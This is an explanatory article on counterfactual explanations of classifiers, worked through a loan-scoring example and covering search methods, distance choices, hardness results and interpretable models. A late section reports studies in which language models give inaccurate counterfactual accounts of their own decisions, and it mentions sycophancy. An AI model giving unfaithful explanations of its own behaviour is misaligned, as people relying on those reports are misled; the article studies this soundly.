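# Counterfactual explanations of black-box classifiers, compared with interpretable models

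## What separates a post-hoc explanation from an interpretable model?

A counterfactual explanation states how someone's data would have had to differ for an automated decision to come out the other way, such as "With £6,000 more income, you would have got the loan." Counterfactuals are part of explainable AI (XAI), the area of machine learning research that tries to make the decisions of computer models understandable to people. Some XAI researchers leave the model as it is and use a separate procedure to produce an explanation afterwards. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and counterfactuals are one kind. Other researchers build an interpretable model, whose form is restricted so that a person can follow how it gets from input to output. Researchers disagree about which approach to use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist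 Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for interpretable models whenever a decision seriously affects someone's life.

### A loan decision

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past data, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Each input is described by features, such as an income, a debt, or the presence of a word in a document. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a classifier formally as a function that assigns a class to every point in the feature space, which contains every combination of the features' possible values. Most of those points describe no real person, but the function still classifies them, so one can ask what the model would have decided about a slightly different applicant.

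Many classifiers reach the class by way of a number, the score, which they compare with a cut-off, the threshold. Take a bank that uses two features, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1.0

The bank approves applicants who score 0 or above. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £8,000 scores 1.5 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the bank refuses her. If her income had been £36,000 or her debt £5,000, either change alone would have raised her score to exactly 0 and she would have been approved. The average applicant has an income of £40,000 and a debt of £6,000, and scores 0.4. The typical spread around the average is about £10,000 for income and £6,000 for debt, so the £6,000 rise in income and the £3,000 cut in debt are similar in size, at 0.6 and 0.5 of a typical spread.

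The decision boundary is the border in feature space where the decision changes. For this bank it is the straight line income = 20 + 2 × debt, and anyone on the line or on its high-income side gets the loan. A neural network with hundreds of features also has a boundary, but it is folded and has too many dimensions to draw. A counterfactual explanation requires only one point where the decision is different, so it can be given without drawing the boundary.

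### Black boxes and models a person can read

Rudin distinguishes between black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and those that their owners keep secret. If a complicated model is published, outsiders at least know which variables it uses and can analyse its parts, whereas they may not even be able to run test cases on a secret model, however simple it is. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Its documentation indicates that people could readily understand it if the company published it. The loan formula is also a black box to the applicant as long as the bank keeps it secret, even though anyone who can multiply could follow it.

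Interpretability is harder to define. Rudin describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain, and she denies that an all-purpose definition can exist. The usual examples are linear formulas with few terms, small decision trees and short lists of if-then rules. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, repeat two informal definitions from earlier work: interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, or the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. The second has the advantage that one can test it by giving someone the model, hiding its outputs and checking whether she predicts them correctly.

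*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) says, roughly, that inherently interpretable models provide their explanations in the same way as they compute their decisions. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, and definitions of it vary in a way that matters for counterfactuals. Rudin describes an explanation, in the most common use of the word, as a separate model that should replicate most of what the black box does. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) similarly describes post-hoc methods as approximating the black box's reasoning from its record of inputs and outputs. These descriptions suit LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model around one input, but they suit counterfactuals badly, because a statement like "an income of 36 would have brought approval" is not a model. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)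 in Computational Pathology*, use a wider definition that covers counterfactuals, in which a post-hoc method is a separate procedure applied to an already trained model.

The wider definition also doesn't require the model to be a black box. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) notes that post-hoc methods also work on top of interpretable models. The bank could publish its formula and still send each refused applicant a counterfactual, and some applicants would probably appreciate the shorter explanation.

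A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it explains, so the two can disagree. Fidelity is how closely the explanation agrees with the model's behavior. Rudin points out that an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its reader cannot tell which cases are wrong. An explanation can also match the model's outputs without describing how the model calculates them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model that uses race could match most of the predictions even though the original model does not use race.

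Part of a single counterfactual is easy to check by entering its values, here an income of 36 and a debt of 8, into the bank's model. If the model approves, the statement about that point is true, however complicated the model is. The check has to use the bank's actual model. Ignatiev and colleagues observe that some counterfactual methods work from a simpler model fitted near the applicant, and that these methods offer no guarantee about the classifier itself.

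Explanations can also be local, covering one decision or a small neighbourhood of similar cases, or global, covering the behaviour of the whole model. Carrillo and colleagues note that someone who can interpret a model globally can explain any single prediction, whereas understanding the whole model from single predictions takes a lot of collecting and aggregating. Counterfactuals are local explanations, while the loan formula describes the whole model and so also explains each decision.

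Terminology in this field is inconsistent. The usual opposite of "post-hoc" (Latin for "after this") is "ante-hoc" ("before this"), and "intrinsic" is a common alternative. Some texts use "ad-hoc" instead, but the word has opposite meanings in different texts, and only the context shows which is meant. Carrillo and colleagues class intrinsically interpretable methods as a particular case of "ad-hoc" methods, while *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) has a section on "Interpretable Models vs. Ad-hoc Explainers", where the ad-hoc explainers are algorithms that researchers add to a black box.

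*(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) calls "ante-hoc" a more ambiguous term than "post-hoc", because some writers use it for models that are transparent to people in general and others for models of restricted form that an expert with the right training can follow. Concept-bottleneck models are a borderline case. These neural networks first predict concepts that people have names for, such as "dead tissue" in a microscope image, and then derive a final label from them. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), some authors count such networks as inherently interpretable, but their explainability comes from special intervention in the design, which a truly inherently interpretable model would not need.

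### Where counterfactual explanations come from

The idea of a counterfactual explanation is older than its name in machine learning. Programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned with hand-written rules could justify a conclusion by citing the rule's conditions. For example, a program could say that a tax cut is appropriate because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit. One can restate that as a counterfactual, "if inflation were lower, the program would not recommend a tax cut". This worked only because people had written the rules. When researchers began to learn models from data, they often had no readable rule to cite.

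*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) defines an explanation as a set of words in a document such that removing all of them changes the document's class, but removing only some of them does not. Its example is the classifiers that screen web pages for firms that do not want their advertisements next to pornography or hate speech. Both the advertisers and the owners of blocked pages want to know why a page failed. For one page, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Without these six words, the classifier no longer labels the page as adult content. "Welcome" makes sense in this set because many adult sites open with a welcome notice asking visitors to confirm their age.

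A document classifier may have from ten thousand to a million words as features. At that size, even a linear model, the textbook example of an interpretable model, is a list of weights too long for anyone to understand by reading it. Whether a model is readable depends on its size as well as its type.

Martens and Provost set credit scoring aside because regulators often required lenders to be able to justify every possible decision in advance. In practice, they wrote, the only models accepted were linear ones with a few well-understood variables. Three years later, however, the refused loan became the standard example of a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) opened *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* with an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They named Martens and Provost's work as the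 closest to their own in machine learning, but that method could only delete words, and they saw no easy way to extend its search procedure to quantities like income.

Their definition has a fixed form: a system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values; if those variables had instead had certain other values, "and all other variables had remained constant", it would have returned a different score *p′*. The condition that other variables stay constant is important but easy to overlook. The refused applicant gets her loan with an income of 36 only if her debt stays at 8. If her debt rises to 9, her score is −0.1 and she is refused again.

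Wachter and colleagues were writing amid a dispute over whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Opening the black box seemed to them a poor way to provide one. Companies guard their models, and the inside of a model may be of no use to a layperson anyway: a small network they trained to predict law students' grades from three features already had 941 weights. A counterfactual bypasses the inside and describes how the decision depends on facts about the person. They wanted explanations to serve three aims:

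- to help the person understand why the system reached the decision;
- to give her grounds to contest it;
- to show her what she could change to get a better result in future, under the current model.

In the loan example, an applicant whose letter gives 36 as the income that would have got her the loan learns that her recorded income was too low. If she earns 37 and the bank's records are wrong, she has grounds to complain. If the records are right, she knows what income to aim for.

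Counterfactual explanations have their philosophical basis in David Lewis's 1973 work on sentences of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case". Lewis held that such a sentence is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Wachter and colleagues replace worlds with points in feature space, and their ideal counterfactual changes the feature values as little as possible. They leave open how to measure closeness, which philosophers never agreed on, and they often prefer several different nearby counterfactuals to a single closest one.

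Ignatiev and colleagues stress that the philosophical reading covers all the closest cases, while many programs return only one point, found by heuristic search or by minimising a distance. Suppose closeness means changing as few features as possible. Then the refused applicant's closest approved cases are every income from 36 upwards with her debt unchanged, and every debt from 5 downwards with her income unchanged. A program that returns "an income of 36" gives only one of these infinitely many cases.

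A counterfactual explanation describes how the model behaves, which may differ from how the world works. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a statement about what somebody believes. If a person trusts a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn, it is true that she would not have trusted a Leo, but this is not evidence for astrology. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, draw the same distinction between explainable AI and causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. A bank's model may favour applicants with higher incomes because income was associated with repayment in past data. If the model would approve an applicant after a pay rise, that does not show that the pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay.

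### Three answers to one refusal

The refused applicant could receive any of these replies from the bank:

- **A counterfactual:** "With an income of £36,000 and the same debt, you would have got the loan."
- **An attribution:** "Compared with the average applicant, who scores 0.4, your income took 0.5 off your score and your debt took off another 0.2."
- **The formula itself:** "We multiply your income in thousands by 0.05, subtract 0.10 times your debt in thousands, subtract 1.0, and approve if the result is 0 or more."

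The attribution assigns each feature a share of one score, as SHAP, another widely used post-hoc method, does. An applicant who has the formula can work out the counterfactual herself, and the attribution too if she also has the averages. She can also work out the bank's decision on her brother, which she couldn't do from her own counterfactual. He earns 45 and owes 14, so his score is −0.15 and the bank would refuse him despite his higher income.

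## How is a counterfactual explanation computed?

Anyone who has the loan formula can find a counterfactual with school algebra by keeping the debt at 8, setting the score to 0 and solving for income. A neural network has thousands of interacting weights, and nobody can rearrange its formula to solve for an input, so programs search for a counterfactual instead. They start near the applicant's data, check what the model outputs there, and adjust the data until the decision changes.

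### The objective and the loop

Wachter and colleagues express the search as one formula:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's real data are x, and x′ is a candidate counterfactual. The model gives the candidate the score f(x′), and y′ is the target score, which is 0 for the bank. The squared difference between the two scores penalizes missing the target. The distance between the candidate and the real data is d(x, x′), and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty relative to that distance.

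Maximising over λ forces the solution to hit the target. If a candidate misses the target by any amount, raising λ increases its penalty without limit, so its maximum is infinite. Only candidates that hit the target have a finite value, which is their distance from the original input. In theory, the solution is therefore the nearest input that scores exactly y′. A computer cannot work with an infinite λ, so Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ, and solve again until the score is close enough to the target.

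Here is the loop on the loan example, with distance in typical spreads, so that £10,000 of income and £6,000 of debt each count as 1. The best candidate leaves income at 30 throughout and changes only the debt:

| λ | Debt of the best candidate | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | −0.300 |
| 10 | 5.83 | −0.083 |
| 100 | 5.08 | −0.008 |
| 1,000 | 5.01 | −0.001 |

At λ = 1, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best candidate is the applicant's own data. Even at λ = 1,000, the best candidate is slightly below the threshold, and the bank would still refuse it. A program therefore has to aim slightly above the threshold or check its final answer against the model.

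The search works like model training, except that it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and found that any optimiser able to train the model worked about equally well. Such optimisers follow the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. These rates are constant for the loan formula but vary in a neural network, where the search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small step makes the result worse although a better answer exists further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other end points can serve as alternative explanations. Restarts make a bad answer less likely, but they do not prove that the best result is the nearest counterfactual.

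This method needs the model's score and its gradients, so whoever runs it needs the weights or an interface that returns gradients. The bank has this access, but an applicant with a refusal letter does not. The method also fails on decision trees, even for the bank, because a tree's output is flat between its cut-offs and jumps at them, so there is no slope to follow. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that researchers commonly use evolutionary methods for such models. These methods keep a pool of candidates, make random variations of the best ones, and repeat.

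### Why the distance matters

The loan applicant can get approval by cutting her debt by £3,000 or by raising her income by £6,000. The L1 distance, also called Manhattan distance, adds up the sizes of the changes. If we first divide each change by the feature's typical spread (£6,000 for debt and £10,000 for income), the debt cut has a distance of 3/6 = 0.5 and the income rise has a distance of 6/10 = 0.6, so the debt cut is nearest. Mixtures fall in between, so £3,000 more income together with £1,500 less debt has a distance of 0.55. L1 tends to give sparse answers, meaning answers that change few features, because changing only the feature that needs the smallest scaled change gives a shorter distance than spreading the change across several.

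Euclidean (straight-line) distance squares the changes before adding them, so it favours several small changes over one larger one. With the same scaling, the nearest approved point now has an income of about £32,500 and a debt of about £6,200, which is less convenient to state in a letter.

The scaling also affects the answer. If debts typically varied by £4,000 instead of £6,000, the debt cut would count as 0.75 and the income answer would be nearest, even though neither the model nor the applicant had changed. Without any scaling, the answer depends on the units. If the bank recorded debt in pounds and income in thousands of pounds, the debt cut would count as 3,000 and the pay rise as 6. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, a 2019 paper, describes this as a key challenge, because features rarely have numerical scales that map onto one another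 in a meaningful way. Dividing by the spread is a convention that measures how unusual a change is among customers, which may have little to do with how hard the change is for a particular customer.

Wachter and colleagues ran into these problems with their law-school network. It predicted first-year grades from race, an entrance exam score and an earlier grade-point average (GPA), on a scale where 0 was the average student. For each student, they searched for input values that would have given a prediction of 0. One student had an exam score of 30.5, a GPA of 3.3 and a prediction of −0.19. With plain Euclidean distance, the search returned an exam score of 30.7, a GPA of 3.7 and a race of −0.65. The data record race as 0 or 1, so no student could have that value, or the 2.02 in another student's counterfactual.

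To fix this, they ran the search once with race held at 0 and once with race held at 1, and kept the nearer result. But the student's counterfactual now had a GPA of 4.4. One grade point counted the same as one exam point in the distance, although GPAs vary far less than exam scores, so changing the GPA added little to the distance. Once they divided each feature by its standard deviation, the counterfactual became an exam score of 33.0 with the GPA unchanged.

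For another five students, the search used L1 distance and divided each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. A few extreme values hardly affect this measure. None of the five counterfactuals changed the GPA. But for two students recorded as Black, the counterfactual combined a higher exam score with being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

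Their second example was a network that estimated diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage from eight variables. They asked what changes would have given each woman a risk score of 0.5, again using the scaled L1 distance, and kept every variable within its range in the training data. Two of the three answers they print change only the insulin level, for example to 154.3, and the third changes both insulin and glucose. In all three, the search stopped at a score of 0.51, slightly above the target.

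### Methods that add something to the objective

A single counterfactual may be of no use to the person who gets it, for instance because it involves a feature she cannot change. DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, returns several at once. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) introduced it, and *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives its objective for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ:

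minimise (1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The first two terms resemble Wachter's. One is an average penalty for not reaching the desired outcome y, and the other is an average distance from the original. According to *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), the penalty is a hinge-style loss, which stops decreasing once a candidate is far enough past the boundary, and the distance again uses the median absolute deviation. An optional last step reduces the number of changed features.

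The diversity term is the determinant of a table of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, between 0 and 1, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Without this term, a program asked for two answers to the loan refusal might return debts of 5.0 and 4.9. With enough weight on diversity, it would return the debt cut and the pay rise, because this pair adds 0.1 to the distance but has a much larger determinant.

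Minimizing this sum does not guarantee that every candidate crosses the boundary, because the user fixes the weights in advance. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that, under default settings, 100% of DiCE's answers changed the decision on two credit datasets, and between 96% and 99% did on an income dataset. On hospital triage data, the share ranged from 68% to 99%, depending on the run. A program can find the failures by entering each answer into the model, but discarding them leaves fewer answers to offer.

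Another weakness of plain distance is that the nearest approved point may not resemble any real customer. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills. Their method looks for a path of small steps through regions where data are plentiful. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), FACE builds a graph whose nodes are the people in the training data, removes links that lead to unfeasible cases, and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest route from the applicant to someone with the desired outcome.

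Length on this graph depends on how crowded the region is. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) writes the length of a link as an integral along the straight line γ between two people:

length = ∫ −log p(γ(t)) · ‖γ′(t)‖ dt

Here p is the estimated density of the data and ‖γ′(t)‖ dt is the length of a tiny piece of the line. Where few people are near the line, p is small and −log p is large, so each step adds more to the total. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the exact shortest route, but only among the people in the data. FACE therefore cannot return an income of 30 and a debt of 5 unless a past customer had those values. The memory needed for the graph also grows with the square of the number of people, so the 2022 study used only a sample of its data.

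Growing Spheres, from *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017), generates random points in all directions around the applicant, farther and farther out, and queries the model on each until one gets a different class. It then tries to reduce the number of changed features. It needs only permission to send queries, not training data or gradients, so an outsider could use it on a secret model.

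The loan example shows how the two steps can miss a simpler explanation. When distance is measured in typical spreads, the growing sphere first touches the boundary near an income of £32,500 and a debt of £6,200. Resetting either feature to its original value brings back the refusal. A simple version of the second step, which only resets features, would therefore keep both changes, even though a larger cut in debt alone would have been enough. Because the method samples at random, it can also miss a small approved region close to the applicant, especially when there are many features.

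### Proving that an answer is the nearest

Exact methods work on the model's internals instead of sampling its outputs. MACE, a method from 2019, translates the model and the distance into logical formulas, then uses a solver either to find a counterfactual within a given distance or to prove that none exists. For the loan, the solver would find none within 0.4 and one within 0.6, and further checks would narrow the smallest distance down to 0.5. For ensembles of trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, researchers have written the same problem as an integer program. Variables that are 0 or 1 record which leaf of each tree the candidate lands in, the constraints require the combined output to change class, and the solver minimises the distance.

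If these solvers finish, they return a nearest counterfactual in the strict sense, within numerical precision, but they may not finish in a reasonable time. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether a counterfactual exists within distance k. "Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. "NP-hard" means at least that difficult.

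| Model | Search for the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with a threshold | Polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Monotonic model (raising a feature can only push the decision one way) | Polynomial time |
| Ensemble of trees | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of linear models | NP-complete |
| Neural network with ReLU units (the common kind that replaces negative values by 0) | NP-complete |

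Barceló and colleagues proved the results for single linear models and neural networks in 2020. Counterfactuals are easy to compute for linear formulas and single trees, the usual examples of interpretable models, and mostly hard to compute for the models that most need a separate explanation. But the models that are easy to read are not always the ones that are easy to search. A monotonic model can be too large to read and still be easy to search, and linear models become hard to search once several of them vote, even if a person could read each one.

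Adding requirements makes the problem harder. If a counterfactual must also be plausible, as measured by a neural network, the problem is NP-complete even for a single linear model.

Artelt and colleagues show that it is also hard in general to find a counterfactual that is provably almost the nearest. They consider Wachter's objective with a fixed λ, for inputs made of yes-or-no features. Unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a value within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, averaged trees, and models that classify by the most similar past cases.

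These are worst-case results, and counterfactuals for a typical bank's model may be much easier to compute. The results also mostly concern yes-or-no features. For continuous features like income, Artelt and colleagues say that little is known about how close the usual gradient methods get to the optimum. They suggest that researchers look for reasonably good counterfactuals instead of the best one, except in applications that need exact answers, where some types of model may be unusable.

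Computational hardness also affects what a recipient can check. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, study models written as logical formulas. Checking that a proposed input gets a different class is fast, but checking that no closer input does is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have been approved with £5,000 of debt, she can test that with one query, but she may have no practical way to check a claim that this is the smallest change that would have worked.

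### Which properties conflict

Amgoud and Cooper define nine desirable properties of explanation methods, which they call axioms. They identify seven sets of these axioms and show that no method can satisfy every axiom in any one of the sets, regardless of computing power.

One impossible set consists of these three:

- **Success:** everyone gets at least one explanation.
- **Novelty:** the explanation contains only feature values that the person does not already have.
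- **Strong validity:** anyone with the values in the explanation gets a different decision, whatever their other features are.

Suppose a model approves a form if exactly one of two boxes is ticked, and an applicant has ticked neither. Advising her to tick the first box works only if she leaves the second one empty, so the advice is not strongly valid. The same is true of the second box, and ticking both leads to another refusal. No set of new values guarantees approval, so a method that requires both novelty and strong validity cannot give her an explanation.

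Most methods avoid this difficulty by weakening validity. Like Wachter's definition, they guarantee a different decision only if the person's other features stay the same. A strongly valid explanation for the loan applicant would have to specify an income that leads to approval whatever the applicant's debt. If no applicant owed more than £20,000, that income would be £60,000.

Another impossible set combines success and novelty with two more axioms: explanations must not be empty, and everyone with the same decision must get the same explanation. At the bank, "an income of £36,000" is new to the refused applicant who earns £30,000, but another refused applicant already earns £36,000 and has more debt. If the refused applicants between them have every possible value of every feature, no value is new to all of them.

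The nine axioms lead to five types of counterfactual, in two forms. A sufficient reason is something whose presence would change the decision, such as a lower debt, and a necessary reason is something whose absence would change it. In Amgoud and Cooper's example of a necessary reason, a model suggests the beach on hot days and no others. The statement "If it had not been hot, the suggestion would have been different" covers both mild and freezing weather. The refused loan applicant has no necessary reason in the strict sense, because changing her income from 30 to 29 would not get her the loan.

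Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce only one of the five types, the local sufficient reason with the weak form of validity. The methods differ mainly in how they rank the candidates. This seems true of the methods above, which mostly vary in how they define "near" and how thoroughly they search.

### Adversarial examples, images and text

Computer security researchers use the same calculation to find adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. DeepFool, an algorithm for attacking image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". Many techniques for finding adversarial examples therefore also work for finding counterfactuals.

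On images, the results are usually bad explanations. Suppose a linear classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and a brightness between 0 and 1. Moving each pixel one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by about 0.39. In the loan example, that would be more than enough to turn a refusal into an approval, yet no human would notice the change to the image. The statement "if these 10,000 pixels had been one step different, the label would have been different" is true, but the reader learns nothing from it about what in the picture matters.

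Wachter and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Attack methods typically use distances that favour tiny changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. In Lewis's terms, they are close to the original but do not come from a possible world. Wachter and colleagues want more research on how to characterise such data before anyone relies on counterfactuals for images.

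This problem is much smaller for a table with two columns, because a person can see at once whether an income of 36 is realistic. But it can still happen there, as the example of the law-school student with a race of −0.65 shows.

Text is difficult for other reasons. Words are discrete, so a gradient cannot move in small steps from "dull" to "engaging". It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two texts. Inserting "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. For this reason, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use one measure that counts edits and another that compares meanings. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, note that even with an agreed distance, searching all possible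 texts for the nearest counterfactual is impractical.

### Asking a language model about its own decisions

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can also classify things, and a user can ask the model what would have changed its answer instead of computing a counterfactual. Mayne and colleagues tested whether the replies are true. They described each case with two to four features in a fixed sentence, which limited the number of possible inputs. One task was to predict from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. They had each model classify every combination of feature values, 1,600 to 1,936 per task, so they knew the whole decision boundary and could look up the nearest counterfactual.

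Seven models asked for a counterfactual without further conditions nearly always gave answers that changed the decision but went much too far. The answers from OpenAI's o3 model changed the decision every time on all three tasks, but they overshot the nearest counterfactual by 16%, 42% and 50% of the maximum possible distance on income, house prices and heart disease. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. That counterfactual is valid for almost any house, so it is a poor explanation of the decision about a particular house.

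When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, the models mostly changed too little. On the income task, the average share of answers that changed the decision fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of answers were an exact nearest counterfactual, compared with 3% without the instruction.

Mayne and colleagues then looked for the cause. Unstable decisions did not explain the failures, since 91% of one model's failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since o3 picked the closest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a DeepSeek model, they found that the model never tried to predict its own decision and wrote about the classifier as if it were some other system. Telling the model to predict its own decisions raised the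 share of working answers only from 21% to 23%.

All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the percentages may well be out of date. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do better. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that size mattered most. On film reviews, the smallest LLaMA model changed its own decision with 4% of its counterfactuals and the largest with 89%. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

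The two findings are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured whether the edits changed the decision and how much of the text survived, without knowing the nearest counterfactual. Large models in Mayne's study could also change the decision when they were free to make larger changes than necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the important words first and then edit only those. The edits came closer to the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant but changed the decision less often, so an explanation can look more sensible to a reader and still be a worse guide to the model.

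Training may help models predict which edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of thousands of such edits. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two variables. They then trained models on such results to answer whether a given edit would have an effect. The trained models got better at this, including on kinds of prompts not seen in training. However, judging a proposed edit is easier than finding the smallest edit that changes the behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that one could run the edited prompt instead.

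The remedy in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) is also to run the model, which sends the changed input to a fresh copy of itself and reads the actual answer. The language model is then queried like any other black box, and queries to large models cost money. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared models' own explanations with search methods on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, using three language models and ten datasets. The models' own explanations were often unstable and only weakly related to what drove the decisions. Search methods were much more trustworthy but prohibitively expensive, since every candidate requires another call to the model. As a compromise, they ask the model which features mattered and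 start the search there. This came close to the quality of a full search for as little as a tenth of the cost.

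## What does an interpretable model show its reader?

The counterfactual "With an income of £36,000 and the same debt, you would have got the loan" gives the refused applicant one point where the decision changes. The bank's formula gives her all of them. She scores −0.3, so any change that adds at least 0.3 to her score gets her the loan. With both amounts in thousands of pounds, that means:

0.05 × (rise in income) + 0.10 × (fall in debt) ≥ 0.3

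This condition covers the pay rise and the debt cut, and also changes that a program looking for a near point would never return. Suppose she takes a job that pays £10,000 more and borrows £2,000 for a car to get there. The sum is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the bank would approve her. She couldn't have worked this out from the counterfactual.

In this sense, an interpretable model contains its counterfactuals. How easily a reader can find them, and what else she can learn in doing so, depends on the kind of model.

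### Linear formulas

The loan formula multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A generalised linear model does this and then converts the sum into a prediction with a fixed function. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is logistic regression, in which the sum is the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 90% chance of repayment means odds of 9 to 1. An optimiser fits the model by adjusting the weights to make the outcomes recorded in the training data most probable.

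Suppose the bank fitted its formula this way to past loans and lends only when the estimated odds of repayment are at least 9 to 1. If the score is the log odds minus the logarithm of 9, the cut-off is 0. The refused applicant's score of −0.3 then means that her estimated odds are e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74 times the required odds. Her odds are therefore about 6.7 to 1, which is an 87% probability of repayment.

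People usually read each weight as an odds ratio, which is e raised to the power of that weight. Each extra £1,000 of income multiplies the odds of repayment by e^0.05 = 1.05, and each extra £1,000 of debt multiplies them by e^−0.10 = 0.90. An extra £6,000 of income multiplies the odds by 1.35, which raises the applicant's odds from 6.7 to 9. The probability of repayment rises only from 87% to 90%, though readers can easily misread the 1.35 as "35% more likely to repay".

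An odds ratio describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, so it is hard to interpret when features move together. Rudin notes that correlated features can lead to very different linear models with exactly the same performance. Suppose the bank records both yearly income and monthly pay times twelve, and the two figures agree for every customer. One model could put a weight of 0.05 on the first figure and 0 on the second, and another could use 0.15 and −0.10. They make identical predictions for every real customer, but in the second model higher monthly pay appears to count against people. The models also give different counterfactuals. If only the yearly figure changes, the applicant needs £6,000 more under the first model and £2,000 more under the second, although nobody's yearly income can rise while their monthly pay stays the same.

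### Additive models

A linear formula assumes that every extra £1,000 has the same effect. A generalised additive model (GAM) drops this assumption and gives each feature its own curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is a probability. The function g converts it to log odds, β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve that a reader can view as a graph. Logistic regression is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues add terms for selected pairs of features and display them as heat maps. The explainable boosting machine is a popular later implementation of this kind of model.

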